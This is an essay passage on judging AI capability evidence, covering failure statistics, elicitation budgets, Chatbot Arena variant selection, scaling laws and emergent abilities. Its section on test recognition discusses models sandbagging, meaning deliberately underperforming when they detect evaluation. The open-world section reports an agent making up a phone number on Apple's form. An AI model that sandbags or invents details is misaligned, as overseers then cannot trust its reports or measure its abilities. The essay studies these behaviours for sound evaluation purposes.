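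A success can also come from a shortcut. In an early run Sabeti's prompt made GPT-3 reject the question of how a computer hard drive works. He noticed that both example questions beginning with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and the model then answered correctly. Before the repair, any correct rejection of a nonsense question beginning with "How" could have come from that one word. (He counted the repaired answer among the 29, so the score is slightly generous.)

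Leaked answers are a particular problem once a failure becomes famous. *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) returns to questions that GPT-3 had got wrong in January, and raises the suspicion that some of the roughly 40 contractors who labelled data for later versions had been correcting the model's answers by hand. That is an allegation, and a model trained on human labels may still have really improved. Still, success on a question that critics have already published is weaker evidence than success on a new one.

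The grading can also be wrong. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, Gwern retried another commenter's questions with better sampling settings and got many better answers. He marked as correct an answer that ginkgo cells have 40 chromosomes, but the other commenter looked it up and found that they have 12 pairs, or 24 chromosomes.

The maxim still holds, but a success proves that an ability is present only if luck, leaks, shortcuts and bad grading are all unlikely. That condition is much easier to meet with a long program that passes new tests than with a one-word answer.

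### How failures add up

If a system succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate consistent with n straight failures at 95% confidence. That rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. After 10 attempts with no success, the success rate could still be as high as 26%, and after 100 it could be as high as 3%.

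Failures count against an ability only under the conditions of the test, and only if the attempts are independent. Repeating the same prompt may not produce independent attempts. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable next token, so a hundred runs provide little more evidence than one. Gwern pointed out in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a 2020 discussion, that GPT-3 could give a wrong answer every time at this setting even if other settings would nearly always produce the right one.

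Repeated failures are limited as evidence when they may share a cause. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the prompt completely prevents a system from showing an ability it has. A system with the ability then has at least a 10% chance of failing every attempt, however many there are. Failures with that prompt can therefore multiply the odds against the ability by at most ten, so someone who starts out 50% confident that it is absent can reach only about 91%. Ten attempts with a different prompt may be stronger evidence than a thousand with the old one.

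When successes are rare, a test's result can depend on the number of attempts. A system with a 5% success rate has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, and a 60% chance of none in 10, so one tester could reasonably report that it can do the task while another reports that it can't. Testers should report separately whether a system can do a task and how reliably it does it. Which matters more depends on the use. A 5% success rate may be enough if a computer can easily check each attempt, because the user can run the system 50 times and keep what works, but it is useless for sending a payment to the right account.

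### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a system to show its best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is a claim about a testing configuration unless it states what elicitation the testers used. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by 37 points, which shows how large the effect of elicitation can be.

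Some of the most systematic evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with limits much looser than usual. Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens and up to 999 submissions, and software summarised older material when the model's working memory filled up. The models made five attempts at each task with feedback on whether each submission was right, and five without.

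The table shows the average gain compared with the usual budget, or with the top of the usual range for the two software benchmarks. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
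| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A failure on HealthBench within the usual token budget is therefore unlikely to be due to a lack of tokens, while a failure on FrontierMath may well be. The gain on TerminalBench is small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

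Part of the improvement depends on generous scoring. McFadyen and colleagues credited an attempt if any submission in it was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Feedback mattered especially on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 points without it. A user who doesn't know the answer can't provide that feedback.

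The study also distinguishes whether a model can solve a task from how reliably it does so. It counts a task as unlocked if a model solves it in at least two of five attempts, and then reports how often the model solves its unlocked tasks. Requiring two successes filters out flukes, but it also often misses tasks that a model can solve only rarely. A model with a 5% success rate on a task would unlock it only about 2% of the time, while one with a 50% success rate would do so 81% of the time. Newer models unlocked more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and on every one except HealthBench they also solved their unlocked tasks more consistently.

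There is a good case that elicitation with simple prompts reveals an ability rather than adding one. Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) points out that a handful of translated sentences can't teach anyone French, so a prompt that improves GPT-3's translations must mostly direct it to knowledge it already has. According to Gwern, their bare prompt, with just the labels "French" and "English", even beat a prompt with ten examples.

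Success is harder to interpret when a model uses an elaborate harness. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built harnesses that raised the scores of weaker ones. On the BigToM benchmark, the best harnesses turned the problems into explicit skills and rules, so some of the ability belongs to the model that wrote the rules. The combined system can do the task, which may be all a customer cares about, but its success is less evidence of the weaker model's ability than success with a plain prompt would be.

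### Whether anyone can show that a system cannot do something

The claim that a system cannot do X under any prompt is falsifiable, even if critics can blame every failure on the prompt, because one clean success would refute it. But no evidence can refute the claim that some untried prompt would work, because there are always more prompts to try. Anyone who answers every failure by appealing to better elicitation is defending this second claim.

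Gwern asks critics to check the prompt and sampling settings, look at where the answers go wrong and try a variety of strategies before they conclude that language models will never do something. He also gives an example of a more informative failure than usual. On a parity task, where the answer is 0 or 1, GPT-3 gave the two answers almost exactly equal probabilities however many examples he added. A weak or badly prompted ability would probably have shifted the probabilities at least a little.

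Under a fair stopping rule, the two sides would agree before the test on the task, the tools and help allowed, and the lowest success rate that would matter. Someone who wants the system to succeed would then develop prompts and harnesses on practice tasks, and check that the set-up works on easier tasks the system is known to manage. If the system fails those too, the set-up may be broken.

The next step is to raise the budget until further increases stop helping. McFadyen and colleagues say a curve has weak growth left if it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling. They use this threshold only to describe their results, but it would make a reasonable stopping criterion if several different approaches have levelled off. A single flat curve may reflect a time limit or a poor harness. The plateau also needs checking again for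 each new model, because on FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while the later ones generally kept improving.

Finally, the testers run enough fresh attempts to bring the upper limit on the system's success rate below the agreed rate. If 3% is the lowest rate that matters, this takes about 100 attempts without a success. They can then say that the system "cannot do X", meaning only that, with this much help and money, it almost certainly succeeds less than 3% of the time. Anyone may reopen the question by showing a success or proposing a specific change that has worked on similar tasks, but the mere possibility of a better prompt shouldn't be enough.

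### Systems that recognise a test

This procedure assumes that the system performs as well as the set-up allows. But a model that recognises a test might sandbag, meaning it deliberately gives worse answers than it could. The failures would then share a cause that more attempts or a bigger budget would not remove. Better prompts might not help either, if the model recognised them as part of a test too.

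Models can often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from a pool of 746, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live setting. The transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test. The main measure is the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect discrimination is 1.

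The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's) scored highest in its family. These scores may partly reflect recognition of writing style. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts.

Li and colleagues had to ask the models explicitly, but some models mention being tested without being asked. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often identified the precise purpose of tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Li and colleagues' review adds that this model wrote about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during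 the training of the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. Written remarks give only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model can do so without mentioning it.

Li and colleagues measured whether models recognise a test, not whether that recognition changes what they do. Other experiments in their review altered the internal signals associated with recognition, and safety-relevant behaviour changed, so there is some evidence of a link. But those experiments concern a model's behaviour more than its ability to solve hard problems. They don't show how often a model that recognises an ordinary capability test scores lower as a result.

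A model that recognises a test can also score higher by using its knowledge of the test to cheat. In a safety test, recognition can make good behaviour poor evidence of how the model acts elsewhere. How much it weakens failures as evidence of inability depends on how likely the model is to sandbag, or fail on purpose. If there is a 1% chance that a capable model would sandbag throughout a test, any number of failures can multiply the odds against the ability by at most 100, which is still strong evidence. If the chance is 30%, the maximum is about 3.

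Testers can reduce this uncertainty by comparing results on an obvious test with results on the same task in a realistic setting. It is harder to show that a model did not recognise the test at all. Li and colleagues treat their measure of recognition as an upper bound, reasoning that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. But they found that a poor choice of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, so a model that fails to recognise a test under one set of prompts might recognise it under another. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

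## Informal probing and single demonstrations

Most people find out what an AI system can do by trying it on something from their own work and reading the answer. This informal probing has no fixed set of tasks or scoring rule. It still counts as a test if a system without the ability would probably have answered worse, and for some abilities it is a good test.

A question written after a model was trained can't be in its training data, though people sometimes unknowingly reuse a question they have seen before. The prober can also follow up. If a model correctly explains why a bridge would fail, an engineer can change the span, or replace the steel with timber, and see whether the explanation changes as it should. Experts may also notice faults that nobody thought to include in a scoring rule, as OpenAI's testers did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. For some abilities, there is little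 other evidence. *Giving your AI a Job Interview* observes that the few robust individual benchmarks concentrate on mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, so they are not much help in judging a model's business advice or empathy.

Some changes are also large enough for an experienced user to notice without a score. In February 2026, in a passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". A skilled programmer's daily use amounts to hundreds of small tests, so the programmer would likely notice a jump from mostly failing to mostly working.

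Most informal probes provide weak evidence. The prober usually knows which system is answering and may expect more from the expensive new one. Probers often test only one system, so they can't tell whether last year's model would have given an equally impressive answer. Few people keep a record of the test, or even of which system they used. Karpathy pointed out in April 2026 that ChatGPT's free voice mode answers very simple questions badly, while OpenAI's best paid coding model can spend an hour restructuring a whole code base. Willison adds that the voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model. Two people who disagree about "ChatGPT" may therefore have used different systems.

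### The selection problem

Suppose each prompt has a 10% chance of producing an impressive answer. The chance that none of 20 prompts produces one is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so 20 prompts yield at least one impressive answer 88% of the time. If someone posts only that answer, the result is real, but readers can't tell that it was the best of 20.

Showing only the best of many attempts weakens a demonstration as evidence. If one system impresses on 10% of prompts and a weaker one on 1%, an impressive answer to a single prompt announced in advance is ten times as likely from the better system. If the prober tries 20 prompts and shows the best answer, the chance that it is impressive is 88% for the better system and 18% for the weaker one, a ratio of about 5. With 100 prompts the ratio is only 1.6, because even the weaker system will probably have produced at least one impressive answer.

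Widely shared examples can be unrepresentative even when everyone who posts them is honest. If a thousand users try one prompt each, the answer that spreads will be the most striking one. Failures spread in the same way. If a good system blunders on 2% of prompts, someone who tries 200 has about a 98% chance of finding at least one blunder to post.

Selecting the best of many attempts matters much less when luck is very unlikely to produce the result. If a system without the ability has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a working compiler, a thousand attempts raise the chance of at least one success to only about one in a thousand. So a reader who sees a single transcript needs to ask how many others there were and how easily a worse system could have produced this one.

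### The "Sparks" paper

The best-known collection of informal probes is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck et al., 2023), a March 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers who had early access to a text-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They said they didn't know what was in the training data and had to assume that the model might have seen every existing benchmark, so they invented tasks that they hoped would show more than memory.

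In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language that describes diagrams as code. It produced a crude but recognisable animal. They then removed the horn from the code, gave the rest to a fresh session of the model and asked it to put the horn back. It correctly placed the horn on the head. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. For many tasks, they printed the earlier ChatGPT's answers alongside as a baseline. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence, but conceded that their approach was subjective and informal.

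Critics, including Gary Marcus, objected at the time that outsiders couldn't check any of this. The version Microsoft tested was not the one OpenAI released, and OpenAI kept the training data secret, so nobody could confirm that the tasks were new to the model. The researchers also worked for Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI. For most of the demonstrations, the paper gives no count of the prompts they tried and left out.

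These objections weaken some of the paper's claims much more than others. A model that didn't connect the code with the shape it draws would be unlikely to put a horn in the right place, so the unicorn is decent evidence of that ability even if the researchers tried a dozen animals first. The follow-up is better evidence, since a memorised unicorn wouldn't help much with altered code. The claim in the title concerns generality, which even a collection of striking successes can't establish, because it depends on how the model does across tasks that nobody picked for their results.

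### GPT-4.5 and the trouble with taste

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model, on 27 February 2025, testers struggled to find a convincing demonstration of what was better about it. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) quotes Karpathy as saying that it used ten times as much pretraining computation as GPT-4. According to Fortune (2025), it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o and was the last model that OpenAI would build by its old method of scaling up pretraining.

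OpenAI described the gains partly in subjective terms, citing warmth, "EQ" and aesthetic intuition. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the rate of made-up answers also fell to 37.1%, from 61.8% for GPT-4o. Willison reports that the score on one coding benchmark rose from 23.1% to 45%, but cheaper models trained to reason at length did better on that test.

In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*, human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three classes. A 57% preference is real progress if it holds up, but a casual user would have trouble noticing it. With fewer than about 200 comparisons, 57% is within the usual margin of error around an even split. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT 4.5 understands subtext, but it doesn't feel like an enormous leap*, the reviewer asked both models for a poem about a rainy afternoon in New York and slightly preferred GPT-4.5's.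 Two of three friends agreed with him in a blind test, but at least two would agree half the time if they chose at random.

Karpathy felt that everything was a little better in GPT-4.5, though "not exactly in ways that are trivial to point to". He then posted answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o to five prompts and let the public vote without knowing which model wrote which. GPT-4o won four of the five. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* gives GPT-4.5's share of the vote in the first three as 56%, 43% and 35%.

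Karpathy's polls had blind judges and a comparison system, and he published a result that went against his own impression. But they used only five prompts, and more voters cannot make up for that. If the models were equally likely to win each prompt, GPT-4o would win at least four of five 19% of the time. If GPT-4.5 won 60% of prompts in the long run, GPT-4o would still win at least four of five 9% of the time. The result is therefore only about twice as likely if GPT-4.5 is no better than if it is somewhat better.

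Some of GPT-4.5's admirers replied that the voters had no taste. Mowshowitz (2025), in *On GPT-4.5*, has some sympathy with this and thinks the model does write with better taste. But he too had preferred GPT-4o's answer on three of Karpathy's five prompts, and he warns that taste can become circular, meaning whatever people with taste prefer. A reader commenting on the essay found the appeal to taste suspicious. When GPT-4 came out, people quickly found puzzles that it solved and GPT-3.5 failed, and nobody needed good taste to see the difference.

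Another commenter suggested that GPT-4o was a poor baseline. It had already improved a good deal on the GPT-4 of March 2023, so GPT-4.5 might have used only three or four times as much computation as GPT-4o. The commenter thought the gain over the original GPT-4 would be obvious. The computation figure was a guess, since OpenAI hadn't published it, but anyone with access to the original model could have checked whether the gain was obvious by repeating the polls with its answers. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o was more useful for deciding whether to pay for the new model than for learning what a tenfold increase in pretraining achieves.

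### Pooling judgements in Chatbot Arena

One person's preference between two poems is nearly worthless as evidence, but a million such preferences might be useful. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, collects preferences like these. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

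The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength and assumes that A beats B with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are their strengths. A lead of 1 means winning 73% of the time. Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, so it can rank two systems that were never compared directly if a chain of opponents connects them. The published score uses a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of decisive votes.

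This method fixes several faults of informal probing. Judges compare answers to fresh prompts side by side without knowing which systems wrote them, and the site counts dull results as well as striking ones. Chiang and colleagues also report that the crowd's votes agree well with those of expert raters.

Seeing two models' answers side by side is especially valuable in informal testing. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Among fourteen pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. People's standards had risen, including those of voters whom the researchers could follow over time, but their comparisons between models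 had not shifted. A user who says from memory that an assistant has got worse, or that progress has stalled, may be reporting a change in their own standards.

Selection can also occur when developers choose which models to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million votes and 243 models and found that some companies had tested many private variants of a model before release. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, some would score higher by luck, so publishing only the best scorer would make that model look better than it was.

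To measure the effect, the researchers entered one model twice, as if it were two different models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but choosing the best of several noisy scores still inflates the result. A margin of 20 points implies a standard error of about 10, and the best score among 27 equal variants would on average be about two standard errors too high. That is roughly 20 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 53% instead of 50%.

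LMArena estimates a smaller effect, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in after release. This is a good reply to the largest numbers in the dispute. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, and the size of the gain depends on the spread they chose between variants.

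Fresh votes remove only the advantage that comes from luck. If voters really prefer one variant, the company keeps it and its advantage lasts. Two versions of another model scored 1,097 and 1,059 in the researchers' experiment, although their margins of error also just overlap. LMArena regards such selection as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on what voters reward. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better, and that the Llama 4 model that topped the ranking was not the one Meta released. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models perform in long, consequential work.

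The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When the researchers trained a model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this test uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as its judge, so it doesn't directly measure how people would vote. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the critics work for Cohere, which has its own models on the site, and LMArena was defending its product. For any model chosen from more than ten tested in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Willison wanted a simpler remedy, a note beside each top score giving the number of variants tested and the scores of those the company didn't release.

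### Open-world evaluations

Chatbot Arena makes informal judgement more reliable by collecting a very large number of short judgements. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) instead studies one long attempt very closely. It describes open-world evaluations along five dimensions, none of which is decisive alone.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
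|---|---|---|
| Openness | A closed test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks, with many dependent steps |
| Number of tasks | A large suite | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set things up | Allowed for obstacles unrelated to the ability |
| Method of evaluation | One overall score | Close reading of the agent's logs |

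They argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a system will do in use. Scores can be too high because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, and because a closed environment leaves out many of the complications of real work. An agent may also fail because a website blocks it until it proves that it is human, and nobody can step in to help across hundreds of tasks or afford to repeat a very expensive attempt hundreds of times. Benchmarks also usually report average performance, while a government or company that wants early warning needs to know the best a system can do with plenty of money and help.

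As a first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They wanted to know whether an agent could handle the steps that were harder than the programming: certificates, a privacy policy, screenshots, compliance forms and a review process outside its control. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer for days at a time. Before the run, they decided that the main criterion would be whether the app got published, and they rehearsed twice without submitting it.

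The agent built a breathing-exercise app, completed the forms and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. Development and submission cost $25 of a total of about $1,000. Nearly all the rest was spent on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without any instruction to save money, the agent changed how it checked and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

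People intervened five times. Four of these interventions had nothing to do with the agent's ability. Apple's rules required some of them, and one followed a crash of the OpenClaw software. The fifth was avoidable. The agent couldn't find login details it already had and asked for help, then found another stored key and carried on.

A benchmark that checked only the outcome would have recorded a pass. The logs also showed that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form. Kapoor and colleagues had told it that they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number. The app had a sound switch that did nothing and an App Store screenshot with visible formatting errors. Apple's approval is therefore good evidence that the agent could get through the process, but not that it could make a good app.

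The paper is frank about the limits of the method:

- Other groups can't repeat a run exactly, and similar evaluations may give results that nobody can compare.
- Differences between runs can exceed differences between agents, so the method can't rank agents cleanly.
- A success under favourable conditions says little about reliability.
- Judging the work takes experts and a lot of their time.
- Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and readers will miss things.
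- Human help blurs the line between what the agent did and what people did.
- The internet changes, so an agent may find an answer online, and next year's run won't be comparable with this year's.

The researchers reasonably treat the trial as a single data point. It is still useful evidence, because a system that couldn't manage the process would have been very unlikely to get an app published.

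### Turning a probe into evidence

Someone probing a model informally can fix most of the faults described here with little effort. The first step is to write down the question, and what would count as success, before seeing an answer. Otherwise people can choose a standard after they see the result. That happened when an Anthropic researcher had Claude agents build a C compiler for about $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues report that enthusiasts were amazed because they compared it with what agents could do before, while critics were not because they compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would produce.

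The prober should also report every attempt. If printing them all is impractical, the number of attempts is still useful, because a reader who knows that an output was the best of 20 can allow for that selection. Publishing the prompts, settings and logs lets other people look for shortcuts and for invented details, such as a fake phone number. They may not be able to reproduce the result, especially if the developer has withdrawn the model, but they can check what happened.

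Judges should compare answers from at least two systems to the same prompts, without knowing which system wrote which answer. The choice of systems depends on the claim. A customer deciding whether to upgrade needs a comparison with last month's model, while someone asking what years of scaling have done needs a comparison with a much older one. In a long task like publishing an app, the person watching the agent will know which system is being tested, but someone else can grade the finished apps without knowing who or what made them.

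A single demonstration that meets all these conditions can show that a system is able to do a particular task with a stated amount of help and money. It can't establish a success rate, because one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate above 5%. It also can't establish an average over many tasks, because it samples only one.

A single demonstration also cannot support a ranking of systems. Suppose one system succeeds at a task 60% of the time and another 30% of the time, and each gets one attempt. Only the better system succeeds in 42% of such comparisons, and only the worse one succeeds in 12%. In the other 46%, both succeed or both fail.

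## What falling loss shows about ability

A developer who enlarges a language model can be fairly sure that its loss will fall, but not that it will give better business advice. Loss is the one test score that scaling improves smoothly. People who expect more computation to bring more ability usually start from that fact, so their argument depends on what a lower loss shows about ability.

### The scaling law

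Researchers measure loss on text that they kept out of training. The most widely used formula for it is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- D is the number of tokens of training text.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text.
- A and B set how much loss a limited model and limited text add to the floor.
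- α and β set how quickly those two additions shrink.

If α and β are both 0.3, using ten times as many parameters halves A/N^α but leaves B/D^β unchanged, so a developer who enlarges only the model soon gains very little. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. With these exponents, if N and D grow by the same factor, halving the loss above the floor takes about a hundred times the computation, and ten times the computation removes only 29% of that loss. GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times the computation of GPT-4, and testers had trouble saying what had improved.

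Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss followed a power law as model size, data and computation increased, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised training very large models on a relatively modest amount of text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) overturned that advice, concluding from more than 400 trained models that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, used the same computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the text, and beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

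The two teams disagreed partly because small models are hard to train well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. They found no usable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. The smooth curve therefore describes the best run at each size, and a badly tuned run can have a much higher loss. The researchers warn that even with good tuning, small errors compound when the curve is extended to much larger models.

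The 2022 rule also minimizes loss only for a fixed training budget, and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which developers now consider. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that recent models tend to train on more text than the rule recommends. They found that, with similar training computation, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, and the smaller model is much cheaper to run.

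### From loss to ability

The argument that falling loss will bring new abilities has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Text records the results of many human skills.
2. Predicting text perfectly would require those skills.
3. Loss keeps falling as developers add computation and data.
4. So the skills will come.

Gwern defends the first two premises with everyday examples. A model will predict the next word badly if it has ice cream "melt" in a freezer or fails to track which characters are dead. Memorising answers only helps up to a point. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method of addition would take up. With enough arithmetic in the training text, the general method takes up less space than memorising the sums.

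But text also contains mistakes. If a passage imitates a confused student, the best prediction of the next word may be a wrong answer. A model with low loss can therefore have a skill and not show it.

The third premise is well supported over the range researchers have measured. But the loss falls towards E, a fitted number that may be higher than the true unpredictability of text, because some patterns may be too hard for this kind of model at any size. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and the formula does not guarantee that a model will reach that level.

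Even if all three premises are true, they don't say how soon any particular skill will arrive.

### The last sliver of loss

That gap is the main point of *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021), an unfinished draft by a blogger who had read tens of thousands of samples from these models. He accepts that loss will keep falling and that a perfect predictor would have a large share of human abilities. But he argues that if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes a hundred orders of magnitude more computation, nobody will ever see it. He describes the possibility that most of the abilities that matter depend on the last reduction in loss before it reaches its floor, which could be so small that researchers would need vastly larger test sets to tell it from noise.

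Gwern's arithmetic shows how little some errors add to a model's loss. In his example, "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" loses one bit. The sentence has 73 characters, so the error adds about 0.014 bits per character. The average added loss is much lower over a whole collection of text, where most sentences don't require a choice of pronoun. He estimates that errors such as forgetting that someone has died add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

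Gwern concludes from this that the last bits are the most valuable, because they require the most of what people call intelligence. He and nost could agree about at what loss the abilities appear and still disagree about whether an affordable amount of computation will reach that loss.

Average loss is also a poor way to detect a rare skill. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million and lowers the loss on that token by 5 bits. The average loss then falls by only 0.000005 bits per token. If one token in 20 is a comma, predicting commas better by 0.1 bits lowers the average a thousand times as much. Measuring loss only on the passages where the skill matters would make the 5-bit improvement obvious, but researchers would have to choose those passages, which raises the same problems as designing a test.

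The best reply to nost draws on gains that people had already seen. Gwern says the argument from prediction had never convinced him on its own, because plenty of methods solve intelligence in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could learn new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, which GPT-2 mostly could not, and the increase in computation this took was practical.

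He says that the loss roughly halved between the two models, from about 3.3 to 1.73. But the first figure is in bits, and the second appears to be in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms and equal to about 1.44 bits. In the same unit, the loss fell by closer to a quarter. Correcting this strengthens his case, since a smaller drop in loss went with the same gain in ability.

nost disputed the gains themselves. When a larger model does better on a prompted task, it may have become better at the task or better at guessing which task the prompt means. On most tasks GPT-3, with 10 to 100 worked examples in its prompt, did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. So either GPT-3 could do much more than its prompts revealed, or its size had added surprisingly little. nost wanted researchers to train a model on a task before testing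 it, as an experimenter puts food at the end of a maze to give a mouse a reason to find its way. In notes added later he conceded that other researchers had already found a way to do this with GPT models, and said that he no longer endorsed everything in the draft.

The gains from GPT-2 to GPT-3 still show that some valuable abilities, or at least much easier access to them, appeared while loss was well above its lowest achievable level. The remaining abilities may not appear until loss is close to that level.

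### Smooth loss and sudden jumps

A model can go from almost always failing a task with many steps to reliably completing it while its loss falls only gradually. The table uses a hypothetical task of 30 steps, each treated as a single prediction with the same chance of success.

| Chance of getting a step right | Loss per step (bits) | Chance of getting all 30 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.152 | 4% |
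| 0.95 | 0.074 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 74% |

Loss falls by about 0.08 bits between the first two rows, and success rises by 17 points. Between the last two rows, loss falls by only 0.06 bits, but success rises by 53 points.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule produces most of the jumps in scores.

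"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, performance on longer answers seemed to improve suddenly as the models got larger. Rescoring the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them made the improvement smooth.

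Small tests made the jump in scores look sharper. A model that gets each of five digits right 30% of the time is well above chance, but it gets the whole answer right only 0.24% of the time. It would score zero on 78% of 100-question tests. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance.

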